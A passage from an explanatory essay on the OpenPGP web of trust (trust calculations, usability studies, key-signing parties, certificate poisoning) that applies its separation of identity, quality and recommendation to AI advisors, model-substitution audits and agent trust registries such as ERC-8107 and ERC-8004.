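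| It should not hide doubtful decisions from the user | No: it treats different keys as independent | No: it makes the same assumption | No: it makes the same assumption |
| The result should be easy to interpret | Easy to use, but hard to explain why the threshold is right | Clear as a limit on misplaced trust | Clear if the introducers really are independent |
| The calculation should be efficient | Yes | Yes in practice, according to Walfield | Exact methods can be very slow, so the prototype estimates |

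Sequoia has to modify a standard path-finding algorithm because a trust signature's depth or domain limit affects which links may follow it. The modified algorithm works backwards from the target key and, according to Walfield, takes milliseconds even on large networks. The probabilistic prototype repeatedly draws a random set of reliable introducers and counts how often a path reaches the key. This is quick but inexact. With the default of 1,000 draws and a threshold of 0.6, sampling error would make it accept K's key, whose exact validity is 0.581, in about one run in nine.

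Reiter and Stubblebine also wanted a method to resist manipulation, and they showed how badly an earlier one, by Beth, Borcherding and Klein, could fail. In their example, A's confidence in B's key rose from 0.649 to 0.998 after one dishonest participant invented three people and used them to create extra paths. Sequoia's flow and Jonczy and colleagues' model both prevent this, because all three invented people depend on the participant who introduced them. The dishonest participant could still succeed by persuading A to trust several of the invented people directly.

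Another principle is that a result based on incomplete information should still be meaningful, since nobody can collect every certification. In both later approaches, a certification that Bob hasn't downloaded can only increase the result, so his result is a lower bound unless he is missing a revocation. In that case, his program may show 120 for a key that has already lost half its support.

Reiter and Stubblebine's own proposal uses the same calculation as Sequoia but measures capacity in money. Each signer states how much she will pay if the certification is wrong or the owner of the certified key misuses it. The capacity of the smallest cut is then the least that a deceived user can claim. In their worked example, one cut has a capacity of $130 but the smallest has a capacity of $50, so the key is insured for $50.

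Stating the amounts in money makes their meaning clear. It also removes the need to decide whether two introducers are independent, since someone who certifies a false key with two keys owes both sums. Signers are liable whether they were careless, bribed or deceived by a false passport. But Agrawal and Jutla point out that the method doesn't specify what the insurance costs or how signers should set the amounts, and that users have to pursue each liable signer themselves. The insured sum is also only the amount Bob could recover if Mallory reads his letter, which isn't what he asked. Recovering money may be enough for a purchase, but it is little comfort if the letter reveals a confidential source.

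None of the three approaches in the table shows Bob the assumption of independence, which Reiter and Stubblebine considered a serious fault. They thought software should let the user decide whether the introducers are independent, although they admitted that the user may not know either. Their earlier system, PathServer, displayed the separate paths to a key instead of only a score. From this, Bob could see that Alice's key depends on Carol and Dave, and ask them whether they had checked the same passport.

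## What users and certifiers did in practice

Asking Carol and Dave about the passport helps Bob only if he knows what an introducer is for and they checked the document with some care. This can fail in several ways, and each needs a different remedy. Bob may confuse validity with introducer trust, or find the program too hard to use. His introducers may certify keys carelessly, or their certifications may never reach him.

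### Twelve people and PGP 5.0

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) evaluated PGP 5.0, a version with a graphical interface that its makers advertised to novices. They first went through the program themselves to predict what a beginner would misunderstand, then watched twelve people use it. Almost everything they wrote about confusing validity with trust is expert prediction from the first part.

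PGP 5.0 displayed validity and trust ratings for every key in the same window. Whitten and Tygar thought users might read the two words in their everyday senses and set the ratings accordingly. They also expected many users to miss that PGP calculates validity from the trust ratings. A user might rely on the validity column and casually change a trust rating, not knowing that this could make other keys valid.

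They proposed hiding both columns from beginners. Experienced users could bring them back, but only with the automatic calculation turned off. That would prevent accidents, but introducer ratings would then serve only as notes, and users would have to judge the certifications on each key themselves.

Each test participant played the coordinator of a political campaign. All were experienced email users, and none could describe the difference between public-key and conventional cryptography. They had 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a secret itinerary and send it to five team members. The members' keys were on a public key server, and the campaign manager had signed all five, including the manager's own.

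| What happened | Participants | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the secret unencrypted by accident | 3 of 12 | Encryption |
| Encrypted with only their own public keys, at least at first | 7 of the 11 who managed to encrypt | Encryption |
| Sent the whole team a correctly encrypted message in the end | 4 of 12 | Encryption |
| Obtained the team's public keys | 8 of 12 | Distribution |
| Wondered aloud whether to trust those keys | 3 of those 8 | Validity |
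| Used the validity and trust ratings to decide | None of those 3 | Validity and introducer trust |

Most of the failures did not involve introducers. The seven participants who encrypted with their own keys had not understood that a sender needs the recipient's key, and another participant generated a new key pair for each team member. Whitten and Tygar also did not include judging a key by its certifications in their list of essential tasks, so nobody had to set a trust rating. Their test is good evidence that beginners struggled to encrypt with PGP 5.0, but it can't show whether they would have assumed that a valid key belonged to a trusted introducer.

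One participant came close to recognizing the problem. He noticed that the campaign manager had signed all the keys and took this as evidence that he could trust them. But he had downloaded the manager's key from the same server, so an attacker could have forged all five. He also assumed that the manager had checked her colleagues' keys.

### A key marked "unknown"

The vocabulary still confuses users. In *How to setup trust?*, posted to the GnuPG users' mailing list in October 2025, Cerqueira (2025) asked about the word "unknown", which his program showed beside each user ID on Werner Koch's key. He wanted to know whether it referred to trust or to validity. He had certified the key locally, set its trust to marginal and updated the trust database, but the word had not changed.

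The display referred to validity. GPGTools' *What is Ownertrust?* points out that rating a key's owner doesn't change the key's validity, so the marginal rating could not have changed the display. The local certification should have changed it, because a user's own certification is normally enough to make a key valid. But Cerqueira had certified the key at level 1, which is for keys the signer has not checked. GnuPG ignores level 1 certifications by default, which is probably why the display didn't change.

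The first reply, from Bohm (2025) in *How to setup trust?*, added to the confusion by saying that "trust" is PGP's concept of validity and then describing a separate database of "ownertrusts". Cerqueira went to read the handbook, the manual, the FAQ and the list's old messages about trust.

Other users had similar difficulties. One concluded in 2024 that signing a key also marked it as trusted. Klöcker (2024), in *Help With GPG trust model*, replied that "trusted" is ambiguous in OpenPGP and suggested "certified" for this case. Pyromania (2025), in *Multiple issues in GPG documentation*, answered a user who had spent hours working out how to certify and trust a new user ID, and suspected that many confused newcomers never report their problems.

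People who have no difficulty seldom write to a help list, so these messages can't show how common the confusion is. Cerqueira's question does help show where it arises, because he already knew that trust and validity were different but couldn't tell which one he was looking at. A display that read "validity: unknown" would have answered his first question. Bohm's reply comes closer to confusing the concepts themselves, because it calls one by the other's name.

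### An unofficial identity card

Debian, a volunteer project that produces a Linux distribution, relies on certified keys to attribute work to the right developer. At its annual conference, DebConf, members hold key-signing parties, where they check one another's identity documents and key fingerprints, and they certify the keys afterwards.

A participant described the 2005 party in Finland in *What defines an identity?* (2014). More than 200 people stood in a ring, each with a passport or identity card and a printed list of keys. In pairs, they each confirmed that their own fingerprints on the list were correct, examined each other's documents and moved on. This took over two hours, a little more than half a minute per person. By the end, according to the participant, nobody was checking anything, and people relied on somebody else to speak up if a document looked wrong.

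Requiring certifications from several marginal introducers gives little protection when each signer at a key-signing party relies on the others to check the key. A key could receive 200 certifications this way without anyone having checked it.

The next party took place in Mexico in May 2006. Debian had announced that it would use Len Sassaman's group method because it was faster than the procedure many people knew. Partway through, the developer Martin Krafft began presenting a card that showed his real name but came from the Transnational Republic, which is not a recognised state. Krafft (2006) told Debian's mailing lists that he had not planned the test, but had remembered during the party that he had tried it at two earlier ones.

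The list had 120 numbered keys, and he had shown the card to the key holders who were present. He reported that only about 10 per cent noticed that it was unofficial and asked about it, much the same as at the earlier parties. He had an official card in his pocket to show anyone who refused the unofficial one.

Krafft gave only a rough figure and could count only those who spoke up, so it does not follow that 90 per cent certified his key carelessly. In the thread *Please revoke your signatures from Martin Kraff's keys* (2006), Javier Fernández-Sanguino Peña wrote that he had noted which keys he would not sign, but had not told their owners. He thought Krafft's figure meant little unless Krafft counted the signatures he eventually received. Moritz (2006), replying in the same thread, had also silently turned down people with odd documents, such as a university cafeteria card. Krafft accepted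 the objection, but pointed out that many people never sign any keys after a party. Counting signatures would therefore make the participants look more careful than they were.

Many participants also knew Krafft already. *What defines an identity?* was written by someone who had known him for three years and did not need a card to recognise him. The name on the card was his own, so nobody who certified his key vouched for a false identity.

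A better test would be to send in a stranger with a false name and compare the number of signatures they later received with the number received by a stranger with a genuine passport. But this would also create false certifications, which would be hard to justify in a project that depends on accurate ones.

The discussion exposed a weakness in the participants' safeguard. They expected anyone who saw a suspicious document to warn the others, but Fernández-Sanguino and Moritz had both seen documents they would not accept and kept quiet. They protected their own certifications but did not protect anyone who was relying on them for a warning.

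#### Different standards of care

People disagreed about what, if anything, Krafft had done wrong. Manoj Srivastava, who discovered the card at the party, thought Krafft had presented it in bad faith and called on people to revoke their signatures. Nobody had done so by the time Krafft wrote his defence. Steve Langasek blamed the signers. He argued that if they could not be relied on to check a document themselves, their keys added nothing to the web of trust, and that having no signature was better than having a weak one.

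Krafft thought that a certification should express familiarity with a person. Debian mainly needed to know that the same developer was behind each piece of work, for which the name on a birth certificate mattered little. *What defines an identity?* describes a similar personal policy of refusing to certify strangers based on a government document, but certifying the pseudonym of someone the certifier knows.

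Even people who relied on documents applied different rules. Fernández-Sanguino wanted a passport whose name matched the one on the key letter by letter. Moritz objected that German identity cards are official documents too. He added that German passports give an official spelling without umlauts for names that contain them, so an apparent mismatch may not be a real one.

Bob therefore needs to know an introducer's standard as well as how carefully she applies it. An introducer who certifies pseudonyms can assure him that he is writing to the same programmer as last year. If he needs the programmer's legal name to sue, her certification won't provide it, even if she has never made a mistake. GnuPG's single rating can't record this difference.

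Debian's members kept holding traditional keysigning parties, somewhat more carefully, for a couple of years. They then adopted a procedure that gives people more time to talk and does not require everyone to certify everyone else. Krafft had suggested something similar, with small groups in which well-connected, experienced members would teach the others.

### What the graph of certifications leaves out

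If all 200 people at a party certify one another's keys, they produce 39,800 certifications. Researchers can download such certifications from public key servers and draw them as a graph, with keys as points and certifications as arrows between them.

*Investigating the OpenPGP Web of Trust* (Ulrich, Holz and colleagues, 2011) analysed a snapshot from December 2009 that contained about 2.7 million keys. Only 325,410 of them, or 12 per cent, were usable and linked to another key by a valid signature. The largest group in which a chain of signatures led from every key to every other had about 45,000 keys.

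Within that group, Ulrich and colleagues counted how many keys each user could reach in five steps, GnuPG's default limit. The best-connected quarter of users could each reach at least 30,500 keys. No user could reach more than 40,100, so almost 5,000 keys were out of reach even for the best-connected user.

Ulrich and colleagues point out that these figures are upper limits, because the graph omits users' private ratings of introducers. A user with chains to 30,000 keys may have rated nobody, in which case GnuPG accepts only the keys that user has certified.

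The graph shows that most keys in the large group had only one or two certifications. By default, GnuPG requires three from marginal introducers, so these keys could not become valid through marginal introducers alone, whatever ratings people had given. They needed certification by a fully trusted introducer or the user's own check.

Yamane and colleagues propose calling such a graph a "web of certificates", because the arrows show who certified whose key, not whom anyone trusts as an introducer. Sequoia PGP calls the certificates and attestations in circulation a "soup" that does not yet form a web of trust.

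Researchers in other fields have taken the arrows to show personal trust. *Popularity versus Similarity in Growing Networks* (2011) used PGP data to study how networks grow. It correctly defines a signature as an endorsement of the link between an owner and a key, but later describes the network as representing "real social relationships of trust among individuals". The analysis keeps only pairs who signed each other's keys, which makes it more likely that they had met. But the ring at the 2005 party could have produced 19,900 such pairs in two hours, many of them people who had only spoken briefly and checked each other's passports.

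The same mistake affects judgements of how easily an attacker could manipulate the web of trust. *Authcoin* (Leiding, Cap and colleagues, 2016) proposes replacing it with a system based on a blockchain, a shared record that is difficult to alter. The paper argues that an attacker can easily generate many keys and have them sign one another until they look carefully verified. This could fool somebody who judges keys by the shape of the graph, but GnuPG gives the attacker's certifications no weight until the user rates the owners of those keys as introducers. For that reason, Ulrich and colleagues considered the attack unlikely to succeed.

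*Authcoin* lists four criteria that people typically use to judge trust in PGP, including the number of signatures on a key and its centrality in the network. The list does not include private ratings. Leiding, Cap and colleagues also state that users do not verify one another carefully because they have no incentive to, but they give no measurements of how carefully users check.

### Dead email addresses

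Leiding and Dähn (2016), in *Dead Letters to Alice*, asked how many people named on public keys could still receive email. They took 3,183,950 different addresses from an October 2014 snapshot of a key server and tested them between February and July 2015. For each address, their software contacted the mail server, started to deliver a message and stopped before sending any text. If the server rejected the recipient, they counted the address as dead. Some servers accept any recipient, so they first tried a long nonsense address and excluded the servers that accepted it.

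About 41 per cent of the addresses were dead. For 28 per cent of all addresses the mailbox did not exist, and for another 13 per cent the domain had disappeared or had no usable mail server. The mailbox existed for about 35 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive.

When Leiding and Dähn retested a random 1 per cent of the addresses, 141 that had been dead now had working mailboxes, although they believed the dead results had no margin for error. That is about 1 per cent of the dead addresses expected in such a sample, so it hardly changes the total. Abandoned accounts are probably a larger source of error, because an existing mailbox may belong to someone who stopped reading it years ago.

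Leiding and Dähn recommend treating keys with dead email addresses like revoked ones when calculating trust. This makes sense for someone who wants to send email, but the owner can still sign software with the key, and a dead address does not make her earlier certifications of other people's keys any less careful.

Leiding, Cap and colleagues go further in *Authcoin* and cite the 40 per cent figure as a reason to question signatures connected with dead addresses. But the figure covers every address on the key server, and only one key in eight in the 2009 snapshot was both usable and linked to another key. The figure therefore can't show what proportion of active introducers had dead addresses, let alone how carefully they had checked anyone.

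An old address can still cause a validity problem. If Alice's domain lapses and Mallory registers it, he receives mail sent to the address on her key. Carol's certification was correct when she made it, but Alice no longer controls the address. Bob has no reason to lower Carol's rating, since she could not have prevented this.

### Junk certifications

The old key servers accepted certifications from anyone and never deleted them. In 2019, attackers exploited this by flooding keys with junk certifications. Wolf Iszaevich (2025), in *A certificate-poisoning-resistant protocol for the synchronization of Web of Trust networks*, describes how the attack works:

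1. The attacker generates a large number of throwaway keys and certifies Alice's key with each of them.
2. Her key, which would normally take up less than 100 kilobytes, grows to tens of megabytes.
3. The attacker uploads it to one key server, which passes it on to the others.
4. Bob downloads the key, and GnuPG may become unusable when it tries to read it.

The junk certifications have no effect on validity, because Bob has not rated the owners of the throwaway keys. PGP's separation of key validity from trust in introducers works as intended here, but key distribution fails. Alice may have to move to a new key, and the people who certified the old one then have to check and certify the new one.

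GnuPG and the key server keys.openpgp.org responded by restricting which third-party certifications they accept. This stops the flood but also keeps out useful certifications. Suppose Bob fully trusts Carol, who has certified Alice's key. If he downloads the key without Carol's certification, his program has no basis for treating it as valid. Bob rated Carol correctly and she checked the key correctly, but he still has to get her certification some other way.

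Wolf Iszaevich proposes that a key server publish Carol's certification of Alice's key only after Alice has approved it with her private key, which would block throwaway certifications. He modified Hockeypuck, a widely used key-server program, to do this and reports that the change stopped the attack in an experiment. Alice could also refuse to publish genuine certifications. That might make her key harder to validate, but it would not help an impostor, because leaving out a certification never adds support to a false key.

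Bob can also get keys from sources that the key owner's email provider or employer controls. According to Sequoia PGP, how a key reaches a user can be a clue to whether it is genuine. Publishing a key through the Web Key Directory requires control of a web server for the email domain, and publishing one through DANE requires control of the domain's DNS records.

Such a source resembles a partly trusted introducer. Bob could, for example, assign the web server for example.org a trust amount of 40 and count it only for addresses at that domain. A key from that server would still need another 80 for Sequoia to fully authenticate it. The server could support the claim that a key belongs to an address, but it would not help Bob find out whether the person using the address is really called Alice.

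### Where people still use it

Some users accept a key on first contact instead of relying on introducers, as some guides recommend. When a user wondered whether anyone still cared about the web of trust, Hansen (2026, *Questions about web of trust, new keys*) replied that it was irrelevant to some people and irreplaceable for others, but gave no figures. He thought the most common use was probably in companies that run their own certificate authority. The company certifies each employee's key, and the employees' programs accept any key with that certification. He also mentioned software projects that use a master key to certify the key for each release.

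Hansen described two ways to replace an old key without starting again. The owner can certify the new key with the old one, as Hansen did before revoking a key in January 2017, or sign messages with both keys for a while so that people come to associate them. Either method helps to show that the keys have the same owner, but neither is safe if someone has stolen the old private key, because the thief could use it to do the same for a new key of their own.

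In Hansen's company example, each employee needs to rate only one introducer, so the company doesn't need marginal trust or long chains of acquaintances.

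## Separating an AI advisor's identity, advice and recommendations

In Hansen's example, the company chooses a certifier for its employees. People who want advice from an AI system often have no one to make that choice for them. Suppose Maya runs a small business and wants to open a branch abroad. For two years she has asked an AI advisor, A, about ordinary tax matters, and her accountant has checked enough of its answers for her to rely on it. Another company claims that its newer advisor, B, is much better at international tax. Maya doesn't know enough about international tax to test the claim, so she asks A whether to use B.

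She needs to answer three questions about each advisor:

1. Which system is it?
2. Is its advice good?
3. Does it choose other advisors competently and honestly?

Maya's two years with A mostly help her answer the second question, and only for ordinary tax. A may give sound answers about payroll and still be a poor judge of B, or A's operator may earn a commission on every customer A sends to B.

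Audun Jøsang, a computer scientist who studies trust, distinguishes functional trust, which is relying on someone to do a task well, from referral trust, which is relying on someone to recommend others who do it well. A patient may rely on her family doctor to choose a surgeon without wanting the doctor to operate. In a chain of recommendations, the last link needs functional trust and all the earlier ones need referral trust. Maya places referral trust in A to choose an advisor and functional trust in B to advise her.

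PGP has a judgement for the first question (validity) and one that resembles the third (introducer trust), but none for the second (quality). PGP users could judge quality by other means, as Abdul-Rahman's researcher did when she asked the data supplier for a sample. But Maya is asking A about the quality of B's advice. If she had only PGP's two judgements, she would have to fit quality into one of them. She might then accept B's advice because she had confirmed that it came from B, or accept B's choice of further advisors because B's own advice was good.

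### What an AI identity claim covers

A PGP fingerprint identifies one key, which never changes, but the name "advisor B" can refer to several things, and each can stay the same while the advice changes.

| What the claim names | What can still change |
|---|---|
| The provider | The model, since providers offer several and replace them |
| The model version | How the provider compresses and runs the model |
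| The weights, the numbers a model learned in training | The instructions, the tools and the documents supplied to it |
| The instructions | The model that follows them |
| The running instance | Its conversation history and stored notes |
| The responsible operator | Everything technical |

Suppose B's operator adds one sentence to B's instructions, telling it to prefer arrangements that need the operator's paid services. The provider, version, weights and hash of the weights stay the same, but B's advice gets worse. Even if the claim also covers the instructions, B's answers can still change when it reads a misleading web page or stores a false note from an earlier conversation.

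Providers also change a model's output without meaning to deceive anyone. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, lists several choices that honest providers don't document, such as default instructions, penalties for repetition and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words.

A precise claim gives Maya more information but goes out of date sooner. If A recommended a particular version of B with particular instructions, the recommendation no longer strictly applies once the provider updates either. If A recommended "anything from B's provider", the recommendation lasts longer but covers models that A has never assessed. Knowing the operator's name helps Maya least in predicting how B will behave, but she needs it if she wants to complain or sue.

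### Detecting a substituted model

Maya's software reaches B through an API, a connection that sends a question to the provider's computers and returns the answer. The service's operator can save money by passing her questions to a cheaper model while charging for B. If Mallory signs with the wrong key, the signature doesn't verify, but Maya usually receives only text, which carries no comparable proof of which model wrote it.

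Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect such substitutions. In many of their tests, the substitute was a quantised copy of the same model, which stores the weights less precisely and so costs less to run. One method, model equality testing, works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the claimed model.
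2. She measures how much the two sets of answers differ, word by word.
3. She shuffles all the answers together, splits them at random into two sets and measures the difference again. She repeats this many times.
4. If the original difference is larger than at least 95 per cent of the random ones, she concludes that the API is serving something else.

This test wrongly flags an honest provider about 5 per cent of the time. With smaller models, it detected the quantised copies in fewer than 20 per cent of trials, and usually in about 5 per cent, no better than its false alarm rate. It worked better with larger models, but when the provider mixed genuine and substituted answers, with a fifth coming from the substitute, the detection rate again fell to about 5 per cent. The trusted copy must also run under the same conditions as the API, because even reputable providers running the right model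 can produce large differences when their software differs.

The other methods have different weaknesses.

| Method | What Cai and colleagues found | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise a model's style | About 50 per cent accuracy on quantised copies, the same as guessing | Works much better between different models than between copies of one |
| Ask the model what it is | It usually gave its family or developer, but gave details such as its size correctly less than 5 per cent of the time | A hidden instruction can make it give another name |
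| Give it a standard test | Llama 3 70B scored 78.17 per cent on a general-knowledge test, and its quantised copy 77.84 | A provider can recognise the test and send those questions to the genuine model |
| Compare exact answers with the randomness turned off | No exact match with a local copy in 100 queries | Ordinary differences in hardware and software change the words |
| Compare the probabilities the model gives to each word | The strongest method that uses only software | The auditor needs her own copy of the model, and the provider can withhold the probabilities |
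| Run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor | Under heavy load, it processed less than 3 per cent fewer words | The provider has to adopt it, and users have to trust the hardware maker |

Cai and colleagues consider the sealed processor the most robust of these, because it can prove which weights and software produced an answer. It is the closest of them to a signature check. But the proof concerns only the first question: it would show Maya that B wrote a piece of tax advice, but not whether the advice was right.

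Substitution also appears to happen outside the laboratory. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer access to well-known models, often at a discount or in countries the makers don't serve. They found 17 such services whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. They audited three of them in depth, testing 24 endpoints, each advertised as a particular model. Eleven failed an identity check that compares a model's answers to chosen questions with the known answers of many models. Another three differed substantially from the official versions.

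On a set of medical examination questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 83.82 per cent of the time through Google's own API and about 37 per cent of the time through each of the three resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that poor or unusual answers show that a service doesn't reproduce the official one, but that an unstable connection or different settings could be the cause instead of a substituted model. A match with another model's fingerprint is evidence of substitution, but it doesn't prove it or show that the seller meant to deceive. The results also cover only these three services, which the researchers chose partly for their popularity.

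These studies show why Maya should judge a model's identity and the quality of its answers separately. The quantised copy of Llama was not quite the model a customer had paid for, but it did almost as well on the general-knowledge test. The resellers' version of Gemini would have been a dangerous source of medical advice, whatever model it really was. Maya can't tell from a failed identity check how bad the answers are, or from bad answers which model wrote them.

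Newer tests try to catch providers that use a substitute model for only some answers. *API-TAIL* observes that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution adds individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. It tests for those outliers and reports needing few queries. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares services with reference fingerprints of 16 models and estimates what share of requests went to a substitute.

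However good such tests become, Maya can't rely on a single check, because a service that passes today may use another model tomorrow, as Zhang and colleagues warn. Bob has to check a key's fingerprint only once, because his program will recognise that key whenever he uses it again.

### ERC-8107: a web of trust for agents

Several proposals would let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, look up how far to trust one another. One of them, *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025), borrows directly from OpenPGP. It proposes a registry on Ethereum, a public blockchain that also runs programs. The proposal was created in December 2025 and has the status "Review", meaning it is open for comment and not yet a finished standard.

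The registry identifies each agent by a name such as alice.eth from the Ethereum Name Service (ENS). Whoever controls a name can sign an endorsement of another name, with a trust level of "marginal" or "full". The other two levels are "unknown", which is the default, and "none", which marks an endorsement the signer has withdrawn. An endorsement may apply everywhere or only within a scope, such as finance or gaming, and it may have an expiry date.

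A forum post that introduced *ERC-8107* described trust as spreading through chains of signatures in the way GnuPG does it. The current text is more precise. It adopts OpenPGP's levels and paths but not its calculation of validity. The version on Ethereum's standards site gives the replacement in code. Someone who wants to admit an agent to a joint task chooses a gatekeeper, the agent whose endorsements will count, and supplies a path of endorsements from the gatekeeper to the candidate. The registry doesn't search for paths itself. It accepts the one it receives only if it passes all these checks:

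1. The path isn't too long. The default limit is five endorsements and the maximum is ten.
2. No agent appears twice.
3. Every endorsement has at least the required level, which is marginal by default.
4. No endorsement has expired, if the user has asked for this check.
5. No agent on the path has denied the next one, and the gatekeeper has denied none of them.
6. The path passes through at least one agent from a required list, if the user has set one.

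The registry never adds marginal endorsements together. At the default settings, a chain of five marginal endorsements is enough to admit an agent. If the gatekeeper were a GnuPG user, her own certification would make the first key fully valid, but the chain would fail at the second key, which has only one of the three marginal certifications it needs. If the gatekeeper requires full trust instead, even a hundred marginal endorsements of the same agent would not admit it, whereas GnuPG would need only three. ERC-8107 is looser than GnuPG at the first setting and stricter at the second. Bryan chose the rule because it gives one clear result for each path at a predictable cost, and he lets applications decide how to combine the results of several paths.

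#### One level for two judgements

The bigger departure from OpenPGP is that each endorsement carries a single level. That level determines both whether to accept the last agent on a path and whether to rely on intermediate agents' endorsements of others. Bryan acknowledges that OpenPGP keeps these decisions separate. His definitions of the levels also mix the two. Marginal means that an agent is "generally trustworthy", while full means that its judgement is as good as the endorser's own verification.

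A has no way to endorse only B's advice. If A endorses B for giving good tax advice, B can also vouch for C, unless the user limits paths to a single endorsement.

An application could restore the distinction by using scopes, although Bryan doesn't suggest this. It could define one scope for giving advice and another for recommending advisors. Each check uses a single scope for the whole path, so the application would need two checks: one that Maya trusts A to recommend, and one that A endorses B's advice. It would also have to avoid two traps:

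- An endorsement without a scope applies wherever there is no narrower one, so a general endorsement of B would again cover both jobs.
- The second check starts from A, so it ignores any denial of B by Maya. The application would have to look that up separately.

#### Withdrawal and denial

Bryan separates withdrawing an endorsement of an agent from denying the agent, which people easily confuse. Withdrawal removes only that link, so the agent can still qualify through other people's endorsements. Denial is a refusal to rely on the agent at all. If Alice trusts Bob, Bob trusts Carol and Alice has denied Carol, then Bob's endorsement can't override Alice's denial, though it can still count for other people.

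Denial is broader than marking someone as not trusted in GnuPG, because it excludes the agent as a partner as well as a recommender. If Maya wanted to ignore A's recommendations but keep using it for tax advice, denial would be too broad.

#### Names that change hands

In ERC-8107, the ENS name is the identity. A name is easier to remember than a fingerprint and stays the same when the key changes, but its owner can sell it. The buyer inherits every endorsement the name has received and takes control of those it has given. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes uses expire within 90 days and that agents watch for changes of control. Neither the name nor the registry specifies which model the agent uses, so the agent's controller can replace the model without transferring the name.

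*ENSIP-25*, a related draft by premm.eth, raffy.eth and colleagues (2025), would let users check that an ENS name belongs to the agent that claims it in another registry. It would not let them check the link between that registry entry and the model.

### Feedback, independent checks and recognition

ERC-8004 is another Ethereum proposal, with separate registries for different kinds of evidence. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) first published *ERC-8004* in August 2025. Its status was still "Draft" in April 2026, but people already use it. Its contracts have been running on Ethereum's main network since January 2026, according to *AgentValve* (2026), which still calls it a proposed standard.

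The three registries work as follows:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and links it to a file that describes the agent and where to reach it. The owner can edit the file or transfer the agent to someone else.
- The reputation registry stores feedback from clients.
- The validation registry is meant to record independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might repeat the computation, examine a cryptographic proof or use a sealed processor.

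In a forum discussion of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the language model behind an agent isn't part of the agent's signature, although the agent's behaviour depends heavily on the model. *ERC-8004* itself acknowledges that its registry can prove that a file belongs to an agent, but not that the abilities advertised in the file work or are harmless. The proposal leaves that to feedback and validation.

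These two registries address Maya's second question, which PGP leaves out, but they do so in different ways, and the kind of validation matters. Repeating a computation can show that a particular model produced an answer, but if the answer gets a tax treaty wrong, the repetition will reproduce the mistake. To find out whether the advice is sound, Maya needs a validator who understands the treaty.

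Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined how people used ERC-8004 on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry operating on any of them, which left only the feedback.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
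| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of faking or ruining a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Even the honest scores are hard to use. Clients choose their own labels for what they are rating, so one score may describe how often a service is online and another how often it succeeds, and averaging the two is meaningless. Xiong and colleagues also found that few feedback records contained evidence that the client had used the agent.

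ERC-8004 anticipates fake reviewers and intends users to filter feedback by reviewer. Maya would then have to decide whose ratings of advisors to rely on, which is the third question in another form. The proposal has no separate place to record that judgement. *AgentValve* points out that a program could lose any amount if it skips the judgement and pays whoever has the best overall score. Its own method limits how much trust can flow from honest agents to a group of fakes, however many the attacker creates, much as Bob's trust in Olga limited what her appointees could add.

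#### Recognition for a named action

*Verifiable Credentials for Recognition v0.9* (Jeyakumar, Chadwick and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general format and doesn't mention AI. A recognition credential is a signed statement that its issuer recognises a person or organisation to perform a specific action. In one example, a learning commission recognises a university to issue bachelor's degrees and a community college to issue associate's degrees. Someone who receives a degree certificate can then check that the right kind of institution issued it.

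Because each recognition names an action, the format could keep Maya's second and third questions apart. An issuer could recognise B to give tax advice without recognising B to recommend tax advisors. The report doesn't define these actions, so this is only a possible use. The format also lets an issuer specify what the output must look like, so a program can check the form of a tax opinion but not whether it is right.

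Jeyakumar and colleagues also warn against relying on a credential just because a peer has accepted it. The recipient has to know why she should trust the issuer to recognise others for that action. They don't specify how she decides, and they offer no equivalent of GnuPG's ratings or OpenPGP's trust depth.

A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published the report in March 2026. Although it is labelled a "Final Community Group Report", it is not a W3C standard or on the way to becoming one, and it describes itself as experimental and unfit for production use.

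| Proposal | Which system is it? | Is its advice good? | Does it choose others well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8107 | An ENS name and whoever controls it | One trust level | The same trust level |
| ERC-8004 | A number, an owner and a descriptive file | Feedback, and validation once it is available | No separate record |
| Recognition credentials | A web identifier for a person or organisation | Recognition for a named action | Recognition for another action, if an issuer defines one |

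### A worked example with three advisors

The following scheme is an illustration, not an existing system. Maya keeps three entries for each advisor, one for each question, and her entries on advice and recommendations apply only to international tax. She borrows PGP 2.6.2's default thresholds of one full or two marginal introducers and uses this rule:

```
accept X's advice if
    I have confirmed X's identity, and
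    either I have good evidence of my own about its advice,
    or 1 full or 2 marginal recommenders recommend it

count a recommender only if
    I have confirmed its identity, and
    I have rated how well it chooses advisors
```

Maya's accountant has reviewed several of A's earlier recommendations and found them well reasoned, so Maya rates A as a full recommender. She reaches A and B through their providers' own services and is satisfied that each is what it claims to be. A's recommendation of B is enough for her to accept B's advice.

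B then tells her that a third system, C, is better still. Maya confirms C's identity too. Her entries now look like this:

| Advisor | Identity | Advice on international tax | Choice of advisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Confirmed | Not accepted; her evidence covers only ordinary tax | Full |
| B | Confirmed | Accepted, because A recommends it | Unrated |
| C | Confirmed | Not accepted; only B recommends it | Unrated |

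A's row shows that an advisor can be a useful recommender for a task it does not do well itself. In B's row, A has recommended B's advice, but nobody has given Maya a reason to rely on B's choice of advisors, so B's recommendation of C does not count. Under ERC-8107's default settings, the same endorsements would form a valid path from Maya through A and B to C.

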